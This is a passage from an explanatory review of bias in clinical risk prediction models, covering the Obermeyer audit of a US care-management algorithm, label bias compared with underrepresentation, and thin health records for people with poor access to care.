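In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) give the example of a score showing that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission. Doctors respond by taking patients off the drug, and fewer of those patients are admitted. If analysts then fit a new model to the original prescriptions and the improved outcomes, it will underestimate how dangerous the drug is. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*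 (2024) describes a similar risk for SPARRA, a Scottish score that predicts emergency admission within a year. SPARRA is recalculated monthly and available to GPs. If GPs give high-risk patients extra follow-up, later scores may underestimate those patients' risk.

Repeated retraining does not necessarily fix this. In the mathematical model that Liley and colleagues analyse, successive scores may settle at a point where they predict their own effect, or they may swing between two values. A patient whose score swings this way would get help after one update and lose it after the next.

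A cost label is probably more likely to widen the gap, because extra help costs money, while an admissions label is probably more likely to narrow or reverse it. Neither loop gives the model evidence of how patient B would have fared with help. *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions* (2026) describes such data as censored by past decisions, possibly to different degrees in different groups.

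The loop can be harsher where doctors reserve a scarce treatment for patients they expect to do well. If a group has had poor care in the past, an accurate model will predict poor outcomes for it. Doctors may then withhold the treatment, and the poor outcomes that follow will seem to confirm the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model can harm patients in this way and still separate good outcomes from bad ones at least as well as it did before doctors used it. The paper also shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed outcomes. The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a treatment that previously went to everyone or to no one.

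Most of this work is theoretical. It shows that refused help can distort later scores, and in which direction, but it does not measure the size of the distortion in real care programmes.

### Missing people compared with wrong labels

If the label causes the problem, adding more people from group B should do little to solve it. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* by deliberately damaging datasets. They compared a historically advantaged group with a disadvantaged one in eight settings, using seven datasets and grouping the people in one of them in two different ways.

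The researchers simulated underrepresentation by removing 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. They simulated label bias by keeping everyone but changing 20%, 80% or all of that group's positive labels to negative, much as a missed diagnosis makes a case look like a non-case. They did not change the test data, and they ran each experiment ten times.

Their main measure was the gap between groups in sensitivity, which they call the true positive rate. A gap of 0.10 means that the model identified a share of positive cases 10 percentage points higher in the advantaged group than in the other group. They also trained a second model to predict each person's group from the other features. The last column below gives the chance that this model ranks a random pair from the two groups correctly, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

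| Outcome and disadvantaged group | Gap, original data | Gap, group removed | Gap, 20% flipped | Gap, all flipped | How well features reveal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income: women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| High income: unmarried or divorced people | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| No reoffending: African American defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Low violent crime: communities not classed as White | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
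| Employment: people not classed as White | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Good credit: people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Disease on chest X-ray: women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Tumour on skin image: people with very dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing people from the disadvantaged group usually made little difference to the gaps. Even with 80% of the group removed, every gap stayed within 0.03 of its original value. Removing the whole group clearly widened the gap in only two settings, both involving women, and narrowed it for unmarried people. This makes sense if the same features predict the outcome in both groups, because a model trained on one could then predict outcomes in the other.

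Flipping labels did much more damage than leaving patients out. With every positive label flipped, the gap grew significantly in six of the eight settings. The contrast was clearest in the chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The model originally detected 44% of women's positive cases. It detected 39% when the training data contained no women, and 3% when the data contained all the women but labelled them all healthy.

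When 20% of women's cases were mislabelled, the model found 40% of women's positive cases, about the same as when the training data included no women. The gap in sensitivity between men and women was larger with mislabelling (0.09 against 0.06 with women removed) because sensitivity for men was higher (49% against 45%).

Flipping every label did not significantly widen the gap in two settings, reoffending and employment, which are also the two where group is hardest to predict from the features. The reoffending model's sensitivity still fell for both groups, from 68% to 7% for African American defendants and from 85% to 22% for White defendants. Because its features carried little information about group, the wrong labels for one group worsened its predictions for both. This is roughly like patients A and B both scoring £7,000.

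Ceccon and colleagues use "proxies" to mean features that reveal group membership, rather than features that stand in for need. When they removed the most revealing features one at a time from the income and employment data, flipped labels had less and less effect on the gap. This fairly directly supports the second condition, that the features must carry information about access or something closely tied to it.

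When some labels are wrong, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data may be better for that group than including it. With 20% of positive labels flipped, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight settings. But most of these differences are well within the variation between runs. For young people seeking credit, for example, the gap shrank by 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.17. Only the result for unmarried people stands out, a reduction of 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and leaving them out also shrank their gap when the labels were correct.

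The chest X-ray result is also inconsistent. The paper reports that omitting women made the gap 0.03 larger, but its separate figures for the two gaps, 0.06 and 0.09, imply that the gap became 0.03 smaller. This is too little evidence to justify leaving anyone out, and Ceccon and colleagues urge readers not to use their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

The experiments are also limited as evidence about health risk scores. Five of the seven datasets are not medical, and the two medical ones consist of images rather than records of care. Ceccon and colleagues added the bias themselves, giving every positive case in the group the same chance of being flipped, whereas real missed diagnoses probably cluster among people who seldom see a doctor. No health service misses every case in a group, so the figures for complete flipping show what is possible rather than what is likely. The original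 labels, including those in the test data, may also be biased. The results support the order of importance suggested by the arithmetic, but they do not measure the size of the error in a real risk score.

### When missing people do matter

Underrepresentation does most harm when the features relate to the outcome differently in the underrepresented group, because the model cannot learn that pattern from other groups' data. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite Koenecke and colleagues, who found that leading speech recognition systems made twice as many errors with Black speakers as with White speakers, probably because the training data contained too little Black speech. They also cite Buolamwini and Gebru, who found that commercial software for classifying gender from photographs did worst on dark-skinned women. More examples would help in these cases, because the problem was too little data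 rather than faulty labels.

Medicine has similar cases, such as the different symptoms some women have with acute coronary syndrome. The type of model also matters. When Ceccon and colleagues used random forests, which combine many decision trees, removing women from the income data widened the gap from 0.10 to 0.30.

Representative data may not be enough for a small group. If a group with an unusual pattern of symptoms has 400 members in a region of a million people, even a dataset covering everyone may include too few of them for a model to learn that pattern. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest oversampling such groups. Where good labels for a disadvantaged group are scarce, Ceccon and colleagues would use them for testing models rather than training, because a test on labels with the same bias as the training data is likely to miss the errors that bias causes.

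## What did the audit of a US care-management algorithm find?

The best-known evidence of this error in practice comes from a commercial algorithm that US hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for care-management programmes. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with the health of almost 50,000 patients at one hospital. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted the cost of care, and Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients.

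Outsiders can rarely make this comparison, because companies keep their algorithms private and health records are confidential. According to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), the researchers found the problem by accident while studying whether care-management programmes work. They had the algorithm's features, its label, its scores and the patients' medical records, so they could measure the error and look for its cause.

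### The hospital and its programme

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients had reported their own race in hospital records. Their average age was 51, and all were insured, 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare. Under their insurance contracts, the hospital bore some of the financial risk of their care, which gave it a reason to look for patients who might become expensive.

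Each year the algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, to predict each patient's total medical spending for the year ahead. It did not use race. The hospital's programme offered help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. If a patient's score was above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent information to their primary care doctor and asked whether the patient would benefit from enrolling.

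White patients outnumbered Black patients by about seven to one. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist not involved in the study, told Scientific American that this imbalance was not a problem because it reflected the data that exist (*Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*). Adding more Black patients would not have corrected the label.

### Equal scores, different health

Obermeyer and colleagues measured health by counting each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure, in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 26.3% more conditions on average than White patients (4.8 versus 3.8).

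At a given score, Black patients' test results also showed higher blood pressure and cholesterol, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using results from other studies, the researchers calculated that gaps of this size imply differences in death rates of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for blood sugar. These are rough estimates, because the researchers did not track deaths among the hospital's own patients.

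The researchers then simulated closing the health gap at the programme's threshold, the 97th percentile. They replaced a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

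Black patients had 1.90 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 1.20 for White patients, but their average score was only slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th. Their scores should have been higher than they were. A headcount would not have revealed the problem, because Black patients were already overrepresented among those identified, at 17.7% compared with 11.9% of the sample.

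The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a score can predict cost accurately and still be too low for how ill a patient is.

### Why Black patients cost both more and less

Care for Black patients at the hospital cost $8,442 a year on average, $902 more than for White patients, because Black patients had more chronic conditions. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less.

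If the hospital and insurers had spent as much on Black patients as on White patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients' average cost would have been roughly $10,240, or $1,801 more than it actually was. Their additional illness would then have raised their average cost about $2,700 above White patients'. Lower spending at each level of illness reduced this difference to $902.

Part of the $1,801 gap reflects which conditions people had, since some cost more to treat than others. When the researchers held the specific conditions constant instead of the number of conditions, the gap fell to $1,144, which is still substantial. This comparison doesn't account for how severe each condition was. Black patients' test results were worse, so adjusting for severity would probably widen the gap.

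The types of care also differed, much as in the national US surveys. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits a year than White patients (4.31 against 4.94), but more emergency visits (0.35 against 0.19) and more days in hospital (0.78 against 0.50). At a given level of health, they had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

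Lack of insurance cannot explain the gap, because everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues point to the barriers of poverty, discrimination and distrust, and cite the Oakland trial. The hospital's data do not show how much each contributes.

### Three models with different labels

If the label caused the error, changing it should change who gets selected. To test this, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, without using race, on two thirds of the data and checked them on the remaining third. One model predicted total cost, another predicted "avoidable" cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would be active that year.

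The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest. A random 3% of patients would account for about 3% of each outcome.

| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

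All three models were much better than chance at finding patients with high costs and many conditions. On these measures, a developer could reasonably have chosen any of them. But Black patients' share of the top group was nearly twice as large with the model trained on the chronic conditions label as with the one trained on the total cost label.

The model trained on chronic conditions found fewer of the most expensive patients. Its top group accounted for 12.1% of total costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on total costs. The two groups' shares of avoidable costs were almost the same (18.2% and 18.7%). This suggests that the total cost model's advantage came largely from finding patients with expensive planned care, which a care-management programme may not be meant to prevent.

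The avoidable cost model also predicted spending, but 21.0% of the patients it selected were Black. This fits the earlier argument that labels based on emergency care can raise the scores of a group that gets less planned care. How bad a cost label is therefore depends largely on which costs it includes.

Even the chronic conditions model fell far short of the 46.5% in the simulation. The simulation replaced White patients with sicker Black patients but never did the reverse, and it used patients' actual health in the year ahead, which a real model has to predict. The 46.5% figure is a useful measure of how unequal the original threshold was, but it is probably too high to expect from a better model.

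### What the doctors changed

Enrolment in the programme did not depend only on the algorithm's score. Doctors could enrol patients who scored below the automatic threshold, set at the 97th percentile, and some patients above it did not enrol. Only 1.3% of the sample enrolled, although 3% scored above the threshold.

Doctors could have corrected much of the algorithm's error if they had recognised the patients it ranked too low. Obermeyer and colleagues checked this by comparing actual enrolment with four simulated ways of filling the same number of places. In the first two, they kept the actual share of patients enrolled at each level of the original score and changed only which patients were enrolled.

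| How the places are filled | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The patients who enrolled included slightly more Black patients than a random selection of people with similar scores, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Enrolled patients also had no more chronic conditions than the randomly selected ones. Using a model that predicted health to choose among patients with the same original scores would have selected people with nearly twice as many conditions.

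This doesn't prove that the doctors judged badly. Enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home, whether their insurance was continuous, and factors the data did not record. Doctors may also have preferred patients who seemed likely to take part or improve over those with the most conditions. Still, their decisions left most of the algorithm's error uncorrected.

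The comparison also doesn't show how doctors would have chosen without the algorithm, because they saw its results first. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that people should compare algorithms with human decisions before concluding that an algorithm makes things worse. In unpublished work on public health, criminal justice and education, Ghani's team found that the algorithms were biased, but less so than the people.

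### The manufacturer repeats the analysis

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores.

The researchers and the company then tried replacing future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, while keeping the same patients, features and training process. The excess fell by 84%, from 48,772 conditions to 7,758.

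This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the measured gap, since only the label changed. It is weaker evidence that the new score was 84% fairer in any broader sense. The new model was trained to predict a health index and then tested against a count of chronic conditions, so part of the improvement was to be expected. A condition that no doctor had diagnosed would be missing from the health data used for both training and testing. The experiment also used stored data, so it did not show how many more Black patients would receive help or whether their health would improve.

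Obermeyer told Nature that deciding which variable an algorithm should use is harder than reprogramming and rerunning it.

### Was cost the right target after all?

In its main defence of the algorithm, UnitedHealth Group, which owns the manufacturer, said the study had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*.

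Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice. Care-management programmes aim partly to save money, and the patients who will cost most may offer the greatest savings. It was also a standard choice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

But a patient can be expensive without offering much scope for savings. Someone who is due to have a planned operation will cost a lot whether or not a nurse telephones every week. According to the researchers, care-management programmes do not reduce costs across the board. They work mainly by preventing sudden deterioration that leads to emergency care, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital interested only in saving money would therefore have had good reason to use the avoidable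 cost label, which found more of the relevant spending and also selected more Black patients. (Not all emergency and hospital care is really avoidable, so this label is a proxy as well.)

Total cost is a better target for setting insurance premiums, because an insurer has to pay the bills whatever caused them. The problem arises when the same prediction is used both to set premiums and to choose people for care programs. In its product sheet *Analyze future risk and health care usage*, the manufacturer, Optum, lists both pricing and choosing the people "who would benefit most from health plan programs" as uses of its risk models.

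### How far can one trust a count of conditions?

The audit compared the cost label with diagnoses, which, like costs, depend on access to care. If doctors missed more illness in Black patients than in White patients, the audit understated how ill Black patients were, and the true gap in illness at a given score is larger than it found. The audit could also have overstated the gap, because Black patients' additional emergency visits and hospital stays gave doctors more opportunities to record a condition.

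The test results partly settle this, because a blood pressure reading or HbA1c level does not depend on whether anyone entered a diagnosis code. These measures also showed that Black patients were more ill at the same score. Patients had to see a doctor to have the tests, though, so the results provide little evidence about people who stayed away. The researchers also checked whether the programme could have distorted the comparison by improving the health of enrolled patients, and ruled out a large effect.

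The objection is stronger against using the chronic conditions model as a remedy. Predicting diagnoses should help people who are diagnosed but undertreated, but it does much less for people like patient B, whose illness is not recorded.

A plain count of conditions also treats mild arthritis and severe heart failure as equal. It is useful for checking whether one group is sicker than another, but a hospital would probably want a finer measure for choosing individual patients.

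### Does the greatest need mean the greatest benefit?

A programme with few places should arguably give them to the patients it can help most, who may not be the most ill. Someone with one badly managed condition might gain much more from a nurse's calls than someone with five well-managed ones. Some patients may be too ill to benefit much from this kind of help.

Obermeyer and colleagues recognise this. Estimating benefit requires working out how each patient would fare with and without the programme, which is much harder than predicting how ill they will be. Health systems avoid the problem by assuming that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most, and the researchers' alternative labels are based on the same assumption.

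The objection applies at least as strongly to the cost model, so it is not a reason to keep that model. The Black patients who missed out on the programme may also have benefited from it, because high blood pressure and high blood sugar, which better-organised care can often improve, were both worse among Black patients at the same score. Confirming this would require a trial that offered the programme to some of these patients and not to others.

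### One hospital and one product

Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, raised a different objection in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. She asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it. She noted that the study had looked at one academic medical centre, and that good practice is to choose patients using several kinds of information, not cost alone.

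Both the algorithm and the hospital's use of it seem to have contributed to the problem. The hospital chose to automatically identify everyone who scored above the 97th percentile, and it could have required other evidence of need. But the gap in health at a given score came from the algorithm, and the manufacturer found it again in national data. Giving the score less weight would have reduced the consequences of the gap without removing it.

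The national analysis makes it unlikely that the hospital's result was a fluke. But it covered only commercially insured patients, so it does not directly show the size of the gap among people on Medicaid or without insurance, which could well be different. The company also ran the analysis on its own data, although it had no obvious interest in confirming the result. Outsiders cannot rerun the original study because the patients' records are confidential, so the researchers published their code with an artificial dataset that imitates the real one.

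Any other model that predicts total cost from past claims probably has the same fault wherever equally ill groups have different costs. This is partly an inference, and the size of the error has to be measured separately for each product and population. In US Senate testimony titled *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) argued that the same error affects poorer, rural and less-educated patients because they also face barriers to care, though the 2019 study compared only Black and White patients.

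### What happened to the algorithm

The study did not name the product, but journalists soon identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusions and the hospital's use of the model "misleading". Optum said that the cost model was only one of many pieces of information for selecting patients, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient was the most important. At this hospital, however, the doctors' knowledge had changed the result very little.

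On 25 October 2019, New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, telling the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare quotes them as calling the results "unlawful in New York", whether or not anyone had intended them. The outcome of this inquiry is unclear.

US senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker then wrote to two federal agencies and five large health companies, including UnitedHealth. According to *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*, from Wyden's office, they asked the companies which algorithms they used and how they guarded against bias. They also asked the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, to commit to investigating discrimination by algorithms.

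More than four years later, Obermeyer told the Senate that the letters had made a great impact, but that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". Many developers still marketed models that predict cost as predicting health needs, and Obermeyer recommended that this not be allowed. At the same hearing, Wyden (2024) said in *Wyden Statement at Finance Committee Hearing on AI in Health Care* that the US health department did not yet oversee such systems.

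Optum was still selling Impact Pro in 2024. On its web page *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, Optum promised to identify the people who "will benefit most" from health programmes and offered forecasts of spending. By then it was also selling the risk engine behind Impact Pro separately, with models that predict hospital admissions and avoidable emergency visits as well as cost. The emergency model is close to one of the alternatives the researchers had proposed. But Optum does not say in the product sheet whether any of the models uses the combined label that reduced the gap by 84%, or how they perform for different racial groups.

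Impact Pro may since have been renamed or absorbed into another product. Optum's November 2025 catalogue, *All solutions*, does not list it by name, but does include the Symmetry suite, which contains the risk engine.

Some public programmes now state aims that go beyond cost. California's Medicaid programme is introducing a single statewide algorithm to find members who are at risk of poor health or "not engaging in needed care", according to the California Department of Health Care Services' *RSST Transparency Summary*. From 1 January 2027, the department will require the state's Medicaid plans to use the resulting risk tiers when they decide whom to contact first. Including people who miss out on care is a clear change from ranking patients by what they will cost, but the algorithm still has to identify those people from whatever records they have.

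## What happens when people with poor access have thinner records?

The main fault in the US care-management algorithm was its label, but a better label would not have been enough for patient B, whose features also look like a healthy person's. Poor access to care removes information from the features as well as the label, so it can lower a person's score even when the label is perfect.

### Blanks and false zeros

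A health record is mostly a list of events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and visits. To train a model, analysts usually turn the list into a table with a row for each person and a column for each feature. The heart failure column shows 1 if the person's list contains a code for heart failure and 0 if it doesn't. Some people with a 0 have had a scan that showed a healthy heart, while others, like patient B, have never had a scan.

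Missing measurements are easier to spot than false 0s, which look the same as true ones. If nobody has taken a person's blood pressure, the table has a blank, so analysts can estimate the missing value or add a column showing whether anyone took a reading.

A false 0 often means that no doctor has diagnosed the condition. It can also mean that a doctor diagnosed it but never entered the code, or that the diagnosis is in another clinic's records. This last problem is common in the United States. *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model*, a study of gaps in US health records, explains that patients often see several unconnected providers and that most record systems miss care given outside their own network.

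Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 people, 100 of whom have heart failure. In both groups, heart failure raises the chance of an emergency admission next year from 5% to 25%. The data include every admission, so the label is accurate. But doctors have recorded the diagnosis for 60 of the 100 people with heart failure in group A and only 40 of the 100 in group B.

If the diagnosis code is the model's only feature, everyone with the code scores 25%. The 1,900 people without it each score about 6%, because 100 of them have heart failure. A programme that admits people with scores above 10% will reach 60 of the 100 patients with heart failure in group A and 40 of the 100 in group B.

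Adding group membership to the model would barely help. Among people without the code, about 5.9% of group A and 6.3% of group B later have an emergency admission. The rates are close because nearly all of these people are healthy. The model could account for slightly more unrecorded illness in group B, but it couldn't identify the 60 people who have it.

### What people report and what their records show

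Researchers need another source of information about people's health to find out how often records miss a condition. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* used surveys from All of Us, a US National Institutes of Health research programme that links volunteers' answers to their medical records. Zink, Luan and Chen (2026) later published a version in the journal Nature Health as *Access to care affects electronic health record reliability and AI-driven disease prediction*, but the figures here come from the 2024 preprint.

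Of the study's 134,513 participants, 42.9% had trouble affording care in the previous year ("cost-constrained" care) and 34.6% delayed it ("delayed" care), for reasons that included cost, nervousness and being unable to take time off work. The researchers described people with neither problem as having "standard" care, which was much more common among White participants than among Black and Hispanic participants.

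After adjustment for age, people with poor access were more likely than people with standard care to report 14 of the 15 most common conditions. By their own account, they had more illness for doctors to record.

For each of 37 conditions, the researchers took everyone who said they had it and calculated the share with no sign of it in their records. For 29 of the conditions, this share was significantly higher among people with poor access. Hypertension was missing from the records of 47% of people with poor access who reported it, compared with 41% of those with standard care. For depression, the figures were 64% and 60%.

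These gaps are small next to the overall amount of missing information. Even among people with standard care, two in five who reported hypertension had no record of it. The records came only from clinics and hospitals taking part in All of Us, so many of these people had probably been diagnosed elsewhere. In a regression that allowed for differences between conditions, poor access lowered the chance of finding a condition in the record by only 1%. The reduction was 2% when the analysis used only the previous year of records, as many prediction models do.

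The study is probably better evidence about unrecorded diagnoses than about undiagnosed illness. Most people know they have hypertension only because someone has measured their blood pressure and told them, so undiagnosed hypertension is likely to be missing from both the survey and the record. Surveys also have errors. Drug use disorder appeared more often in records than in survey answers, perhaps because of stigma.

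The volunteers also probably include few of the people with the worst access. *Sociodemographic Drivers of Delays in Seeking Medical Care*, another study of All of Us, reports that 95% of its participants had health insurance and 85% had been to college.

### Predicting diabetes from incomplete records

The researchers next built a model to predict who would get a first recorded diagnosis of type 2 diabetes within two years. They used data from 52,046 participants whose records did not yet show the disease. The features came from the previous two years of records and included diagnoses, test results, the number of procedures and medicines, age, gender, race and ethnicity.

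The model identified 66.4% of new cases among people with standard care, 58.2% among those with cost-constrained care and 57.0% among those with delayed care. It also gave slightly fewer false alarms in the two groups with poor access. Risk scores that were generally too low for these two groups would produce both differences.

The researchers then added the conditions people had reported in the survey. Sensitivity in the cost-constrained group rose from 58.2% to 69.4%, and the gaps between people with poor access and people with standard care shrank greatly or disappeared. Adding a feature for whether somebody had standard care only slightly improved sensitivity in the delayed group and made no difference to how well the model ranked people overall. This fits the heart failure example, in which knowing that a person had poor access didn't reveal whether they were ill.

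The size of these effects is uncertain because only about 0.6% of the participants, roughly 310 people across all the groups, were diagnosed with diabetes. With around a hundred cases in a group, chance alone could move the measured sensitivity for that group by nearly ten percentage points in either direction. The published confidence intervals are less than two points wide, which seems far too narrow.

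Some of the "new" diabetes cases may not have been new. The study excluded people whose records already showed diabetes, but not people who knew they had it but whose records didn't show it. If the survey asked about diabetes, part of the improvement could have come from people reporting the disease the model was meant to predict.

The researchers also took the labels from medical records and could not check them, so a low score for someone with undiagnosed diabetes counted as correct. Undiagnosed cases probably have thinner records than diagnosed ones, so the model's true sensitivity for people with poor access may be lower than 57% or 58%. *A composite socioeconomic deprivation index from All of Us survey data* acknowledges the same weakness in its analysis, which modelled diagnosis rather than disease.

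Still, asking people about their health is a sensible way to fill in a thin record. Most health services do not collect this information routinely, so someone would have to contact the people who seldom come in. The choice of questions would also matter, because Patient B could report being breathless but not having heart failure.

### Why the usual repairs fail

Statisticians have many methods for dealing with missing data, but most of them require knowing which values are missing. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, studied what happens when nobody knows. In their mathematical model, each person has a true value *z* for some feature, and the record shows

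*x* = *z* × *r*

where *r* is 1 if the value reached the record and 0 if it did not. The chance that *r* is 0 differs between groups, and analysts see only *x*.

During training, the false zeros make the feature look less informative than it is, so the model gives it too little weight. The model then applies that weight to the wrong value when it scores a person with a false zero.

Suppose a group of older patients have four long-term conditions on average, with a standard deviation of two, and each condition adds one point to a patient's true risk. If a random quarter of the records wrongly show no conditions, a linear regression will predict 2.5 points plus half a point per recorded condition. A patient with eight conditions should score 8, but will score 6.5 if all eight are recorded and 2.5 if the record wrongly shows none. If such records are more common in group B, more of its patients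 will get this very low score.

One possible fix is to delete every row that contains a zero before training. In this example, the regression would then learn the correct weight of one point per condition, with no fixed points added to everyone's score. But a patient with eight conditions and a false zero would score 0, lower than before. Akpinar and colleagues saw the same effect in COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending by US defendants. When they hid some people's previous convictions and trained only on the rows without zeros, the model learned the right weights, but the disparity between groups grew. The model trained on all the rows had partly made up for the missing convictions by relying more on related features.

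Analysts can also replace zeros with plausible values. Because nobody knows which zeros are false, they have to replace the true ones too. Many defendants in the COMPAS data had no previous convictions, so this method gave them convictions they did not have. The model had flagged too few people in the group with hidden convictions, and after the replacement it flagged too many.

Dropping the unreliable feature can introduce a new error. In Californian census data, a model without working hours put too many women among the highest predicted earners because it could no longer adjust for women working fewer hours on average (35.4 a week, compared with 40.1 for men).

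These experiments used real features, but the researchers generated the outcomes themselves and added the under-reporting to one group at a time. When they hid the most informative features, such as education or previous convictions, too few people from the affected group were consistently flagged. In theory, too many can be flagged instead when two features both raise risk but seldom occur together, such as visits to a children's doctor and visits to a doctor for adults. The researchers think this is uncommon in practice.

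Akpinar and colleagues also propose their own corrections, which reduced the disparities with little or no loss of accuracy. The corrections need an estimate of how often values go unreported. In the experiments, values went missing at random within each group, but real diagnoses probably don't go missing that way, because people who never see a doctor are likely to be missing many at once.

### When a flag brings scrutiny

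People with poor access do not always have the thinnest records. US government agencies can often see the medical claims of people on public insurance but not private insurance, so the agencies' data may be more complete for poorer families than for richer ones.

Akpinar and colleagues studied this using birth records from one US county. Their model predicted whether child protective services would remove a child from its family within three years. They designed it to imitate the model used by Hello Baby, a programme in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that offers voluntary support to families with newborns.

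The researchers set all mental and behavioural health features to zero for mothers who were not on Medicaid, as if the county had no information about that care. The model then flagged families on Medicaid about 10% more often than with the original data. Black mothers were more likely to be on Medicaid, so some of the increase fell on Black families. The true effect of missing private records could be larger, because the original data probably already lacked many of them.

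Whether extra flags do harm depends on what follows them. In Hello Baby, a flag leads to an offer of support, so privately insured families lose out when the county can't see their difficulties. A flag from a tool that screens reports of child maltreatment can lead to an investigation. Virginia Eubanks, whom Akpinar and colleagues quote, criticised one such tool in the same county for unfairly targeting low-income families, because it relied on data collected only from people who use public services.

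A risk score such as Optum's can be used both to set insurance prices and to select people for health programmes. Someone with a thin record may therefore look cheap to insure and also miss out on those programmes.

### Untested patients counted as healthy

A missing test can produce a false label as well as a false feature. Some definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, rely on a blood culture, so a patient who never has the test counts as not having sepsis. Many developers accept this because a model trained only on tested patients might not work for untested patients.

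Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) studied what happens when records are thinner because doctors test one group less than another, in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*. They use "disparate censorship" for any difference in testing rates, and "undertesting" for a lower rate among people with the same risk. A healthier group should have fewer tests, so a difference in rates does not prove undertesting. Equal rates can also hide undertesting if one group is sicker.

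In their simulation, each patient had ten features that determined their risk, and everyone with a risk of 5 or more had the disease. Doctors tested everyone above a certain threshold and a few people below it. With a threshold of 5, they found every case. The researchers then raised one group's threshold in steps to 7, trained a model that treated untested patients as healthy, and checked how well it ranked sick patients above healthy ones.

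The effect of undertesting depended on how the groups differed:

- If the groups had the same features and the same risks, undertesting produced no gap in how well the model worked for each group, because it could not tell them apart.
- If one group had higher risk and doctors undertested it, the gap widened as its testing threshold rose.
- If doctors undertested the group with lower risk, the gap stayed very small, even when they missed nearly all of that group's cases. The group had few cases to begin with, so there were fewer wrong labels.
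- If the features predicted disease differently in each group, the gap widened as this difference grew.

The second case is the most worrying for minoritised groups, since many have higher rates of a disease and less access to tests for it. The reassuring results depend on the simulation's simplified assumptions that tests are always right and that doctors miss lower-risk patients before higher-risk ones. These assumptions keep patients in the correct order of risk even when many labels are wrong. A doctor who overlooks severe illness because a patient struggles to describe it would violate the second assumption.

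### Do hospitals test some groups less?

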